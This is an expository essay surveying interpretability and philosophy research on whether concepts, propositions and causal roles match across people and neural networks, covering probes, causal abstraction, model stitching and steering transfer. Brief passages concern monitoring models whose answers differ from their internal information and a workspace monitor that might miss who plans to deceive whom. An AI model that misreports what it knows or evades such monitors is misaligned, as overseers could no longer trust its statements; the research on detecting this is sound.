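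Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts in one or two lines, and used a text embedding to measure how similar the definitions were. On their scale from 0 to 1, where perpendicular vectors score 0.5, average similarity ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". Converted to cosines, the average similarity between two definitions of a plant was about 0.57, compared with 0.60 between a definition of a rose and a definition of a flower.

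Between 65% and 73% of the variation between pairs came from some individuals being consistently closer to or further from everyone else. Someone could be far from everyone because they write in an unusual way, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of a concept's meaning is private.

A further test suggests that people's concepts differ less in meaning than in wording. Participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of a concept, such as a tall oak in a forest or a small potted orchid for "plant". A program predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their own definition. It was right 63.0% of the time, and 60.6% when it used someone else's definition instead. Using the person's own definition added only 2.4 percentage points, so most of the information that helped predict the choices was common to the group.

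*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) examined word associations for 7,619 nouns and found only a weak tendency for concepts of things we can see and touch to be more widely shared, with a correlation of 0.166. It also compared people with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025. On 22 of 25 sensitive concepts, such as those to do with violence and discrimination, the model's associations were on average closer to a person's than people's were to each other's. A model that gave average answers could produce this result, because an average is usually closer to individuals than they are to one another. If two people are at 0 and 10 on a line, they are 10 apart, but a model at 5 is only 5 from each. The model's answers also varied far less than people's did.

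Brain recordings, however, provide some evidence of shared structure. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* describes a program that learned to recognise 28 abstract concepts, such as gravity and gossip, from the brain activity of all but one member of a group of English speakers. It then ranked the concepts by how well they fitted the remaining person's activity. Its average accuracy was 0.74, where guessing would give about 0.5, and it beat chance for all 28 concepts. People's brains therefore have enough in common for a program to recognise one person's concept from other people's data, though far from perfectly.

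None of these studies tested whether people in different groups for "finch" apply the word to different birds. If they apply it to the same birds, they are like the colour-blind man and his friend, whose beliefs about the tomato had the same truth conditions even though their tables of colours differed. Someone who identifies content with position would have to accept a rough match as good enough in order to say that these people share a belief. They would then have to explain why two people in different groups are close enough but a vision model and a language model with an overlap of 0.16 are not.

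## Does the match extend from concepts to whole propositions?

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" use the same concepts, but one can be true while the other is false. Suppose we have correctly paired Ada's labels for dogs, men and biting with Ben's. If Ada thinks that the dog bit the man, we can infer from the pairing that Ben's matching thought involves a dog, a man and biting, but we can't infer who bit whom. To match propositions, we also have to match the ways the two agents combine concepts.

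### Homomorphism

Ada and Ben may store events in different formats. Suppose Ada labels dogs K10, men K11 and biting K12, and stores each event as a list of the agent (whoever acts), the action and the patient (whoever the action affects), in that order. Ben labels dogs 1, men 2 and biting 3, and stores each event as a single number, with the action in the hundreds place, the patient in the tens and the agent in the units.

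| Thought | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | K10, K12, K11 | 321 |
| The man bit the dog | K11, K12, K10 | 312 |

Let f(a, b) be Ada's thought that a bit b, and let g(x, y) = 300 + 10y + x be Ben's thought that x bit y. A mapping h from Ada's states to Ben's is a homomorphism if, for every a and b,

h(f(a, b)) = g(h(a), h(b)).

In other words, translating Ada's whole thought gives the same result as translating its parts and then combining them in Ben's format. Let h translate K10 as 1, K11 as 2, and the whole thoughts as in the table. Then h(f(K10, K11)) = 321, and g(h(K10), h(K11)) = g(1, 2) = 300 + 20 + 1 = 321. For the reversed thought, both sides equal 312. To let the action vary too, we can give f and g a third argument.

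A mapping h* could translate all three labels correctly but turn both of Ada's thoughts into 321. We might get h* if the dog did the biting in every example we used to fit it. For the reversed thought, h*(f(K11, K10)) = 321 but g(2, 1) = 312, so h* is not a homomorphism. When the man bites the dog, h* translates Ada's true thought into a false one, even though it matches every concept correctly.

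### Predicting unseen combinations

A homomorphism that is one-to-one and covers all of Ben's thoughts works in both directions, and we can call it a compositional isomorphism. It is much better evidence than a list of matched concepts because it makes predictions. Suppose Ada and Ben each have labels for ten kinds of animal and five actions. They can then form 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 thoughts in which one kind of animal does something to another. If any thought could go with any other, we could infer almost nothing about the other 400 from 50 matched pairs. A homomorphism needs only 15 dictionary entries and a rule for arranging them, so we can fit it to 50 well-chosen pairs and then check its predictions for the other 400.

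The unseen combinations have to include reversals of the ones we used, or h* could pass the test. A prediction can fail even if the dictionary is right, because one of the agents may have no uniform rule for combining its concepts. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, notes that neural networks often perform much worse when familiar words appear in new contexts.

A translation can make perfect predictions and still contain undetected mistakes. Suppose s translates K10 as 2 and K11 as 1, which swaps dogs and men, and translates whole thoughts to match. Then s turns "the dog bit the man" into 312 and "the man bit the dog" into 321. It satisfies the equation for every combination and is one-to-one, but it pairs Ada's thoughts with Ben's thoughts about the opposite events. We can rule out s by letting both agents watch a dog bite a man, which gives us evidence about the causes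 of their thoughts rather than their composition.

Watching the same events doesn't rule out every alternative reading. We could read Ben's 3 as "was bitten by" instead of "bit", and say that the tens digit stands for the subject of the thought. Then 321 means that the man was bitten by the dog, which is true in exactly the same situations as "the dog bit the man". For the same reason, we can't use a test of composition to determine whether M2 means "three-sided" or "three-cornered".

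### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

Whole messages can also match when nobody knows how to divide them into concepts. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied neural networks that learned to send each other lists of numbers while playing cooperative games. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The researchers wanted to translate the networks' messages into English, but had no bilingual speakers and no guarantee that people would say the same thing as a network in the same situation.

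Their solution was to count two messages as equivalent if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For a message z, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each situation x:

p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) ÷ Σ p(z | x′) p(x′),

where the sum runs over all the situations x′ the speaker might be in. This is close to the version of Skyrms's measure that lists probabilities given the signal. The mismatch between z and a possible translation z′ is

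D = Σ p(x | z) log[p(x | z) ÷ p(x | z′)],

which is zero if both messages produce the same beliefs. The method averages this over the contexts in which a speaker would use z, and chooses the translation with the lowest average.

Andreas and colleagues illustrate the method with two languages for three shapes. One has a word for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. If the shapes are equally likely and "many" covers the hexagon and one other shape, the hexagon has a probability of 1 given "hexagon" and ½ given "many". D for "many" is therefore log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The hexagon has a probability of 0 given "few", so D for "few" is infinite. The best translation of "hexagon" is therefore "many".

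In the example, the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size, and the hexagon is large. A translator concerned only with behaviour would choose "few", because only that message guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, even though it is false of a hexagon. So two messages can produce the same action without expressing the same proposition. Andreas and colleagues preferred to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks, not just to cooperate with them.

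They also proved that a rational listener loses little reward when translation closely preserves beliefs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from translation is at most √(2D), where D is the mismatch in beliefs, so a mismatch of 0.02 reduces the expected reward by at most 0.2. For the hexagon, though, the bound is √(2 × 0.69), or about 1.18, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum reward. The underlying problem is that the second language has no word for hexagons. Xu proves a related result for a sender who addresses several agents. Differences in vocabulary limit what the agents can recover, even if every message arrives intact.

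In the driving game, the method's translations carried some of the messages' content but lost a lot of it. A simulated human listener had to decide which of two situations had led a network to send a message. The listener was right 57% of the time with translations that matched beliefs, 50% with random translations, and 45% with translations based on which messages occur in the same situations. With messages from real people, which needed no translation, it was right 77% of the time. The method also chose each translation from a fixed list of human messages, so it couldn't construct a translation for a new combination.

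### Negation, "and" and "or"

In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) looked for regular ways of combining messages. One network took a scene of up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and turned it into a message of 64 numbers. Another network received the message and predicted which objects were targets. Neither was trained on language.

To find out what a message meant, Andreas and Klein gave the second network the same message with different scenes and recorded which objects it picked. They compared these choices with the objects that fitted a person's description, such as "all green objects that are not a triangle". This compares truth conditions across many scenes. The original scene alone would not be enough, because any two successful messages agree about it. The network's choices matched the description for 92% of objects, and for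 35% of messages they matched for every object in every scene.

They next collected pairs of messages in which one matched a description and the other matched its negation. From these they fitted a linear map N that turned the first message of each pair into the second, and applied it to new messages. If N worked perfectly, negating a message and then interpreting it would always give the same result as interpreting it and then negating the description, as a homomorphism requires. For "and" and "or", they fitted a map M such that Mf + Mf′ approximated the message for the combined description, where f and f′ are the two original messages. The table shows how often the second network's choices agreed with the logical prediction:

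| Operation | Single objects | Whole scenes | All scenes for a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| Or | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| And | 90% | 56% | 37% |

This is good evidence in the case of negation, because it covers messages that weren't used to fit the map. The 90% figure for "and" is less impressive than it looks, because a simple rule that picked only exact copies of the original targets agreed on 81% of objects. But the map got every scene right for 37% of messages, compared with 1% for that rule.

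The formula for "and" and "or" can't be extended to "bit", because Mf + Mf′ is the same whichever message comes first. That is right for "red and square", but it would make "the dog bit the man" identical to "the man bit the dog". To distinguish them, we would need one map for agents (the biter) and another for patients (the one bitten), so that swapping the dog and the man changes the sum.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that relate text to images, the difference between the vectors for "not X" and "X" points in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. But adding a fixed direction can't fully capture negation, because negating a proposition twice should return the original, and adding the direction twice moves further away from it. Andreas and Klein's map fits this requirement better because it roughly reflected messages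 through a central point, and reflecting twice returns to the start.

### Which facts belong to whom?

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to read complete propositions from a language model's activity. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method should report that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist, and not the reverse. It relies on an earlier finding that the activity for a word has two parts, which add together:

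activity for "Greg" = vector for Greg + binding vector 1
activity for "nurse" = vector for nurse + binding vector 1′

The vectors 1 and 1′ mark a person and an attribute as belonging together, and Laura and "physicist" have a different pair. Ordinary probes first identify the names, jobs, countries and foods in a passage. The method then assigns each job, country or food to the person whose binding vector fits it best.

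Each test passage described two people and three facts about each. On simple passages, the method recovered all six facts, with no mistakes, 97% of the time. When the researchers replaced the part of the activity that carries binding with a random part of the same size, this rate fell to zero. A typical result then contained about half of the correct facts, as if jobs, countries and foods had been assigned to the two people at random. The probes still identified the right names, jobs, countries and foods in 99–100% of passages, so the concepts matched even though the propositions did not.

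The decoded facts could also differ from what the model said. When Feng and colleagues added the instruction "Always answer the opposite" to the passages, the model's answers gave all six facts correctly only 7% of the time, while the probes still recovered all of them 98% of the time. This is encouraging for logging an AI system's beliefs rather than its statements. But the method was less accurate on passages rewritten as stories, where it recovered every fact only 55% of the time. It also inferred the relation from the kind of word, so a country always meant "lives in". None of the facts involved two people who could swap roles, and Feng and colleagues left the distinction between agents and patients to future work.

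Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found one way models also keep track of the relation. Suppose a passage says that Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, and then that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The activity for each city lies in something like a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each relation, so "Berlin" is in row 2, column 2. When Dai and colleagues moved this activity to the next row or column, the model shifted from its original answer towards the one in the neighbouring cell. Moving the activity in random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

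The rows and columns follow the order in which the passage mentions things. If Ada reads about Sean first and Ben reads about Jose first, they will store the same fact about Berlin in different cells. A translator that matched Ada's row 2 with Ben's row 2 would assign Jose's home to Sean. It has to work out which person each row represents before it can match propositions. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models rely on order most for the first and last items in a list, and more on other cues for those in the middle.

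A model also may not gather all its facts in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on passages in which objects move between boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes couldn't recover the updated contents of all the boxes from the activity at the last word. Someone who compared Ada's and Ben's activity only at the end of a passage could therefore miss propositions that both can use.

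### Who did what to whom?

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested role reversal. They compared four models' activity for each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with their activity for a passive version with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and for a reversed version ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, activity for the original was closer to activity for the reversed version than for the passive one. People who rated the same sentences judged the passive version more similar to the original.

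So a comparison based on distances between whole sentences could group opposite propositions together because they have the same grammar. The models may still have represented who saved whom. In a second experiment with more varied sentences, Denning and colleagues found little sign of roles in the units, but some attention heads, the parts of a network that relate words to one another, did distinguish them. The four models were also small and date from 2018 to 2023.

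Probes of newer models do find roles in the activity. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied three models with 12 or 27 billion parameters. A probe reading the activity at the end of a sentence such as "The doctor treated the nurse" identified the agent about 98% of the time. Using only the "workspace", a small part of the activity that researchers can translate into words, it was right 57–59% of the time, no better than with a random part of the same size (59–64%). Researchers have proposed reading the workspace to monitor what a model is thinking, but such a monitor might show the concepts *model*, *user* and *deceive* without showing who plans to deceive whom. The workspace sometimes matters for roles, though, since removing its most active parts reduced one model's accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%.

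The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe was trained on the same pairs of people it was tested on. A homomorphism requires a model to represent the role of agent in the same way whoever fills it. Dawlah and colleagues tested this by training the probe on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and testing it on a third, such as driver and passenger. The probe was right only 59–64% of the time using the activity at the word for one of the people, and did worse than chance using the activity at the end of the sentence. The models may still have a general way of marking agents that the probe failed to find. In one model, the probe was right 71% of the time using a random part of the activity but 59% using all of it, which suggests that it learned too many details of the two training pairs.

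Training can hide the lack of a general role in a model, just as it can in a probe. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary symbols. In some cases, each symbol appeared only in role A or only in role B during training. The networks still scored nearly 100% on new examples that kept these roles. With the roles reversed, networks trained with 100 symbols failed, but those trained with a much larger set succeeded. The failing networks resemble h*, which works as long as the dog does the biting. Li and Webb also found signs of general roles in networks with very different architectures, so two agents probably don't need the same architecture to combine concepts in similar ways.

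### One model, several languages

Multilingual models are a convenient test case because translators can supply pairs of sentences that express the same proposition. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared grammar in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained a probe to detect each grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, in each of up to 23 languages. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that mark grammatical gender.

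When the researchers removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' accuracy for Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. This is good evidence that the model reuses grammatical concepts across languages, but a shared feature for plurals doesn't show that the model combines concepts in the same way in each language.

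Feng and colleagues' probes come closer to testing that. The probes were trained on English passages but could also decode facts from Spanish ones. They recovered all six facts correctly only 26% of the time, but most individual facts were right, and much of the error came from recognising foods. The same method of binding people to facts therefore works at least partly in both languages.

Memorised facts seem to transfer less reliably. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that recall varies substantially between languages and scripts, and *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) describes knowledge that stays tied to the language of the question. How models represent concepts may partly explain this. According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), models answer more consistently across languages when they map the things a fact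 is about into a shared space.

A model that answers correctly in English and incorrectly in Spanish is a little like Pierre, who accepted "Londres est jolie" and rejected "London is pretty". Its answers don't show whether it lacks the proposition in Spanish or just fails to use it. In one test, Feng and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages. None of the facts in its answers were correct, but their probes still recovered most of the correct facts from its activity, so the model was certainly failing to use information it had.

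## Do matched states do the same causal work?

A model can fail to use information it has, so two agents' states could carry the same information even though only one agent uses it. To rule this out, we have to change the matched state in each agent and compare the effects.

### Causal abstraction

The theory behind such comparisons is causal abstraction. It relates a network to a causal model, which is a short list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. The network implements the causal model if we can pair its states with values of the variables so that changing a state has the same effect as making the matching change to the variable.

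Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task about sameness that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. In their version, someone sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple causal model for the task is:

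- B₁ is 1 if the shapes are the same and 0 if they differ.
- B₂ is 1 if the faces have the same expression and 0 if they differ.
- The answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

Now take a slightly simplified version of their small network. Its inputs are x₁ and x₂ for the shapes (0 for a diamond, 1 for a circle) and x₃ and x₄ for the faces (0 for a frown, 1 for a smile). It has four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

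Its output is y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, where 0 means yes and 1 means no. No single unit stands for B₂, but h₃ and h₄ are equal exactly when the faces match, so we can pair those two units with B₂ and pair h₁ and h₂ with B₁.

We test this pairing with an interchange intervention. We run the network on two inputs, then repeat the first run with h₃ and h₄ set to their values from the second. We do the same with B₂ in the causal model.

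| | B₁ | B₂ | Model's answer | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: two diamonds, a smile and a frown | 1 | 0 | no | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 (no) |
| Run 2: a diamond and a circle, two smiles | 0 | 1 | no | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 (no) |
| Run 1 with the faces' state from run 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (yes) |

The network and the causal model agree. Both original runs end in "no", so the copied state can't have just carried over run 2's answer. It changed the answer because the rest of the network processed the faces as matching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output.

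Running the altered network and then translating its states must give the same result as translating the alteration and then running the causal model. This requirement resembles the equation for a homomorphism.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced a method that learns a rotation of the network's activity so that each variable lies along its own axes. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the sameness task matched the causal model after such a rotation, but not when compared unit by unit.

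### Inheriting content from a variable

Geiger and colleagues argue that a network's state inherits its content from the variable it implements. For a state to represent a property, they require that it carry information about the property, that the system use this information, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. B₂ meets all three conditions for sameness of expression. Its value depends on whether the expressions match, the answer depends on its value, and if we set it to 0 when both faces are smiling, the answer is wrong. Since h₃ and h₄ together have the same causes and effects as B₂, they represent sameness of expression too.

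This is close to conceptual role semantics, but it answers the charge of holism better because only the connections in the causal model count. Two networks could differ in everything else they do with faces and still share this content. The difficulty is that someone has to choose the causal model. Ada's K7 and Ben's M2 can inherit the same content from a model with a single variable for whether a figure is a triangle, but they may not if the model has separate variables for counting sides and counting corners.

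The argument also assumes, as Geiger and colleagues state, that the inputs and outputs already have content. If we replace the faces with arrows that point up or down, B₂ has the same place in the causal model but now represents sameness of direction. So a causal match inside two networks can extend shared content from their inputs and outputs to their internal states, but can't create it.

Mistakes raise a further problem. Suppose a network nearly implements the causal model, but one pair of different faces puts it in the state it usually has for matching faces, and it answers wrongly. We would naturally say that it misrepresents those faces. But the network perfectly implements a second causal model, in which B₂ is 1 if the faces match *or* are that particular pair, and on that model it has made no mistake. This is the "triangle or square" problem from theories of information again. Geiger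 and colleagues suggest that the first model may still explain more, for instance because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct such errors. That seems right, but it means that the causal model that fits best doesn't always give the right content.

### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

If two networks implement the same causal model, their corresponding states do the same work. For most tasks, though, nobody knows which causal model to try. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without saying what it is. They call two algorithms interpretively equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their measure, congruity, approximates this as follows:

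1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts that have no effect on how it does the task. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. Check whether the first network's activity is at least as similar to its own variant's activity as to the second network's. Score 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one network's activity into the other's and back.
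3. Do the same starting from the second network.
4. Repeat all this n times and add up the scores to get s. Congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If each network is always closer to its own variants, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If each is closer to its own variants three quarters of the time, congruity is 0.5. If each is closer only half the time, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1, because the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

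Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six networks by hand, each with a different algorithm. Four sort the list and check the result, while two count and look for duplicates. They then generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Average congruity was 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure therefore distinguished sorting from counting even though the networks gave almost the same answers, and it also reflected the similarity among the sorting algorithms.

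They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 solve this task in one way and the Pythia models in another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but it is weaker evidence than the first experiment because models in one family have similar designs and training, so their activity could be alike for reasons unrelated to this task. A test in which GPT-2 and Pythia use the same algorithm would show whether congruity is also high across families when the algorithm is shared. Sun and Toneva also couldn't explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between one of the smaller Pythia models and the medium GPT-2.

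Their theorems show that, under certain assumptions, a large enough difference in activity implies that the algorithms differ. Similar activity guarantees similar algorithms only if the implementations of each algorithm don't differ widely.

A low score also doesn't show that two networks represent different results. When a sorting network and a counting network both accept a list, each represents the list as containing every number once. If having the same truth conditions is enough for two states to express the same proposition, the networks represent the same proposition but compute it differently.

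### Moving states from one model to another

Congruity only compares two networks' activity, whereas model stitching puts one network's state into the other. Researchers learn a map from the first network's activity to the second's, insert the mapped state into the second network, and let it finish the computation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, warns that successful stitching does not show that the two networks do the task in the same way, because the map only needs to produce a few states that lead to the right behaviour and can rely on activity that had no effect in the first network. Grant notes that other researchers have successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks.

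Grant's own method is a stricter form of stitching. It learns a rotation for each network, then exchanges only the part of the activity that matters for behaviour, in both directions. In one task, a network must respond once for each item it sees. If we move the count from a network that saw five items into one that saw two, the second should respond five times. Using such tests, Grant found that networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task they learned.

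Other researchers move single directions between models instead of whole states. A steering vector is a direction that they add to a model's activity to shift its behaviour in a particular way. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they had similar effects in most cases. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered a larger model with vectors from a smaller one. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that make a model answer in a particular language worked well for some languages but not others, and vectors for following general instructions about format did worse.

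In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction in a model's activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. If a transferred direction has the same causal role as the receiving model's own, it should also have the same side effects on other words. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should raise its tendency to produce "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across 56 pairings of models, the side effects of the transferred directions and the receiving model's own had a rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. The best linear map, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it, reached 0.85 and 0.78. A rotation fitted on shuffled word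 pairs gave no positive correlation.

Murphy and Brostow also transferred directions from language models to models that process images. In one test, they added the "elephant" direction minus the "dog" direction to one half of a composite of two dog photos. The image model should then detect an elephant in that half only.

| Receiving model | Measure | Carried direction | Receiver's own | Shuffled control |
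|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures | Reports the new object in the altered half only | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| SDXL, which draws pictures | Draws the new object | 55% | 89% | at most 0.2% |
| 19 image classifiers that never saw text | Rise in the new object's score | 3.10 | 13.5 | 0.06 |

The last row is the most relevant to whether models converge without shared training on text. The effect is real but only 23% as large as the effect of the classifiers' own directions. About two thirds of it also went to related categories, so pushing towards one breed of dog would largely push towards dogs in general.

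These results do not easily extend to private labels. Murphy and Brostow defined each direction by the word or category it leads to, and fitted the rotations on words that both models share, so the pairs came from public labels and did not have to be discovered. Much of the agreement was also present in the models' output vocabularies. With Qwen3-VL-2B, directions taken directly from the language model's output layer succeeded 78% of the time on whole pictures, compared with 84% for directions traced back through its inner layers. The experiments are still good evidence that corresponding directions have similar effects on the models' output.

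In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between three language models on ordinary sentences, without labels for the concepts they planned to test. They then used the maps to carry over two kinds of direction for truthfulness and for positive sentiment, one for detecting the concept and one for pushing the model towards it. The detectors kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own detectors. The pushes kept 44–93% of the effect, and did worse than the detectors in 11 of 12 comparisons.

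In Chalmers's terms, the models' states seem to match more closely in the information they carry than in how the models use them. The evidence for this is only moderate. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, and some of the lost effect may be due to the maps, which fitted the test passages less well than ordinary text. But even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for changing it, so two states can match as detectors without matching equally well as causes.

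Whole states are harder to move than single directions. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) used a learned map to predict one model's state from another's. For three pairs of models with similar architectures, the closest match to the prediction was the correct state 45–50% of the time, well above chance. The paper concludes that transfer depends on architecture and is a transfer of the vehicle, "not of meaning". This caution makes sense for a matching score, because a map could pick out the right vehicle without showing what the state contributes to later processing.

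### Many causal models for one network

So far we have assumed that each network implements only one causal model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is on and that not both are. Or it could check whether only the first is on or only the second is.

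Méloux and colleagues found 85 different parts of the network that gave the right answers by themselves. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, or more than 45,000 in total. They also tested two candidate algorithms using interchange interventions. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

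The claim that a state inherits its content from the variable it implements faces a serious objection. If the same state implements "at least one input is on" under one causal model and "both inputs are on" under another, the claim doesn't determine which content the state inherits.

Some of this conflict may come from forcing every state to be either 0 or 1. Suppose a hidden unit adds up the two inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If we count the unit as "on" when its activity is above 0.5, it represents that at least one input is on, and if we raise the threshold to 1.5, it represents that both are. Both interpretations follow from a more detailed one, that the unit represents how many inputs are on, so we would have no reason to choose between them. This won't reconcile every pair of interpretations, since some place the same step in different parts of the network. Those could both be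 correct if the network works out the answer twice, but intervening on one part while leaving the other intact may not reveal that.

The result means that whether two agents' states match can depend on which causal model we use. There are tens of thousands of models to choose from, so requiring K7 and M2 to match under just one is far too lenient, though requiring them to match under all of them may be too strict.

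### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow maps of unlimited complexity between a network's states and a causal model's variables, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, that no two inputs produce the same state in any layer, and that every output is reachable from every layer.

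The proof resembles Newman's objection to Russell. Each input produces a distinct state, so a complicated enough map can recover the input from the state and assign the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After an intervention, the map can select a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to produce a different state for each input.

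Researchers have sometimes found such maps in experiments. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the ones about John and Mary, and a causal model with a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Maps restricted to rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

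The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it. Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms on the sameness task, and for one of them accuracy stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps.

### Do simple maps that generalise solve the problem?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. On their minimal definition, a network implements every algorithm that some map can find in it, but most claims of this kind explain very little. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. A child who solves the sameness task by comparing two relations should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. A map made to fit one set of inputs gives no reason to expect this. They add that a map is more likely to generalise if it picks out states that the network uses, which is one reason to prefer linear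 maps.

Using simple maps is not a sufficient safeguard. Even a rotation, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, has 4,096 × 4,095 ÷ 2, or about 8.4 million, adjustable numbers. Sutter and colleagues found that even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned some of the task themselves. Allowing only simple maps can also exclude real representations. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's place in a sequence, which someone who allowed only linear maps would miss.

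Generalisation is the better test. Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. Similar maps had scored almost perfectly on new sentences with familiar names, so whether a map generalises depends on what we hold back. Murphy and Brostow's rotations passed a fairly demanding test, in which none of the 300 test words shared a stem with the words used for fitting. Sadeghi and Becker used a harder test, fitting their maps without the texts that defined the concepts, and their directions still kept much of their effect.

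However, generalisation doesn't rule out all of Méloux and colleagues' rival interpretations. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, and the interpretations already agree on all of them, so there are no new cases to test. Training a network on more tasks helps somewhat. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size to compute several logical functions at once, the number of interpretations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, but adding more made no clear difference. When a network uses the same state for many tasks, there are fewer ways to describe what that state does, though usually still more than one.

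## When is translation between two agents guaranteed?

So far we have looked for a translation between two agents by fitting a map and testing it, but even one network can fit thousands of causal models. Several theorems give conditions under which a translation must exist, whatever the agents look like inside. They first assume that the agents make the same predictions. Quine saw that this isn't enough by itself, because two agents can agree about everything observable and still explain it differently.

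In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out what else two agents need for translation to be guaranteed. Each agent has a probabilistic model that explains its observations using hidden variables. The agents divide the observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of values for X₁ and X₂.

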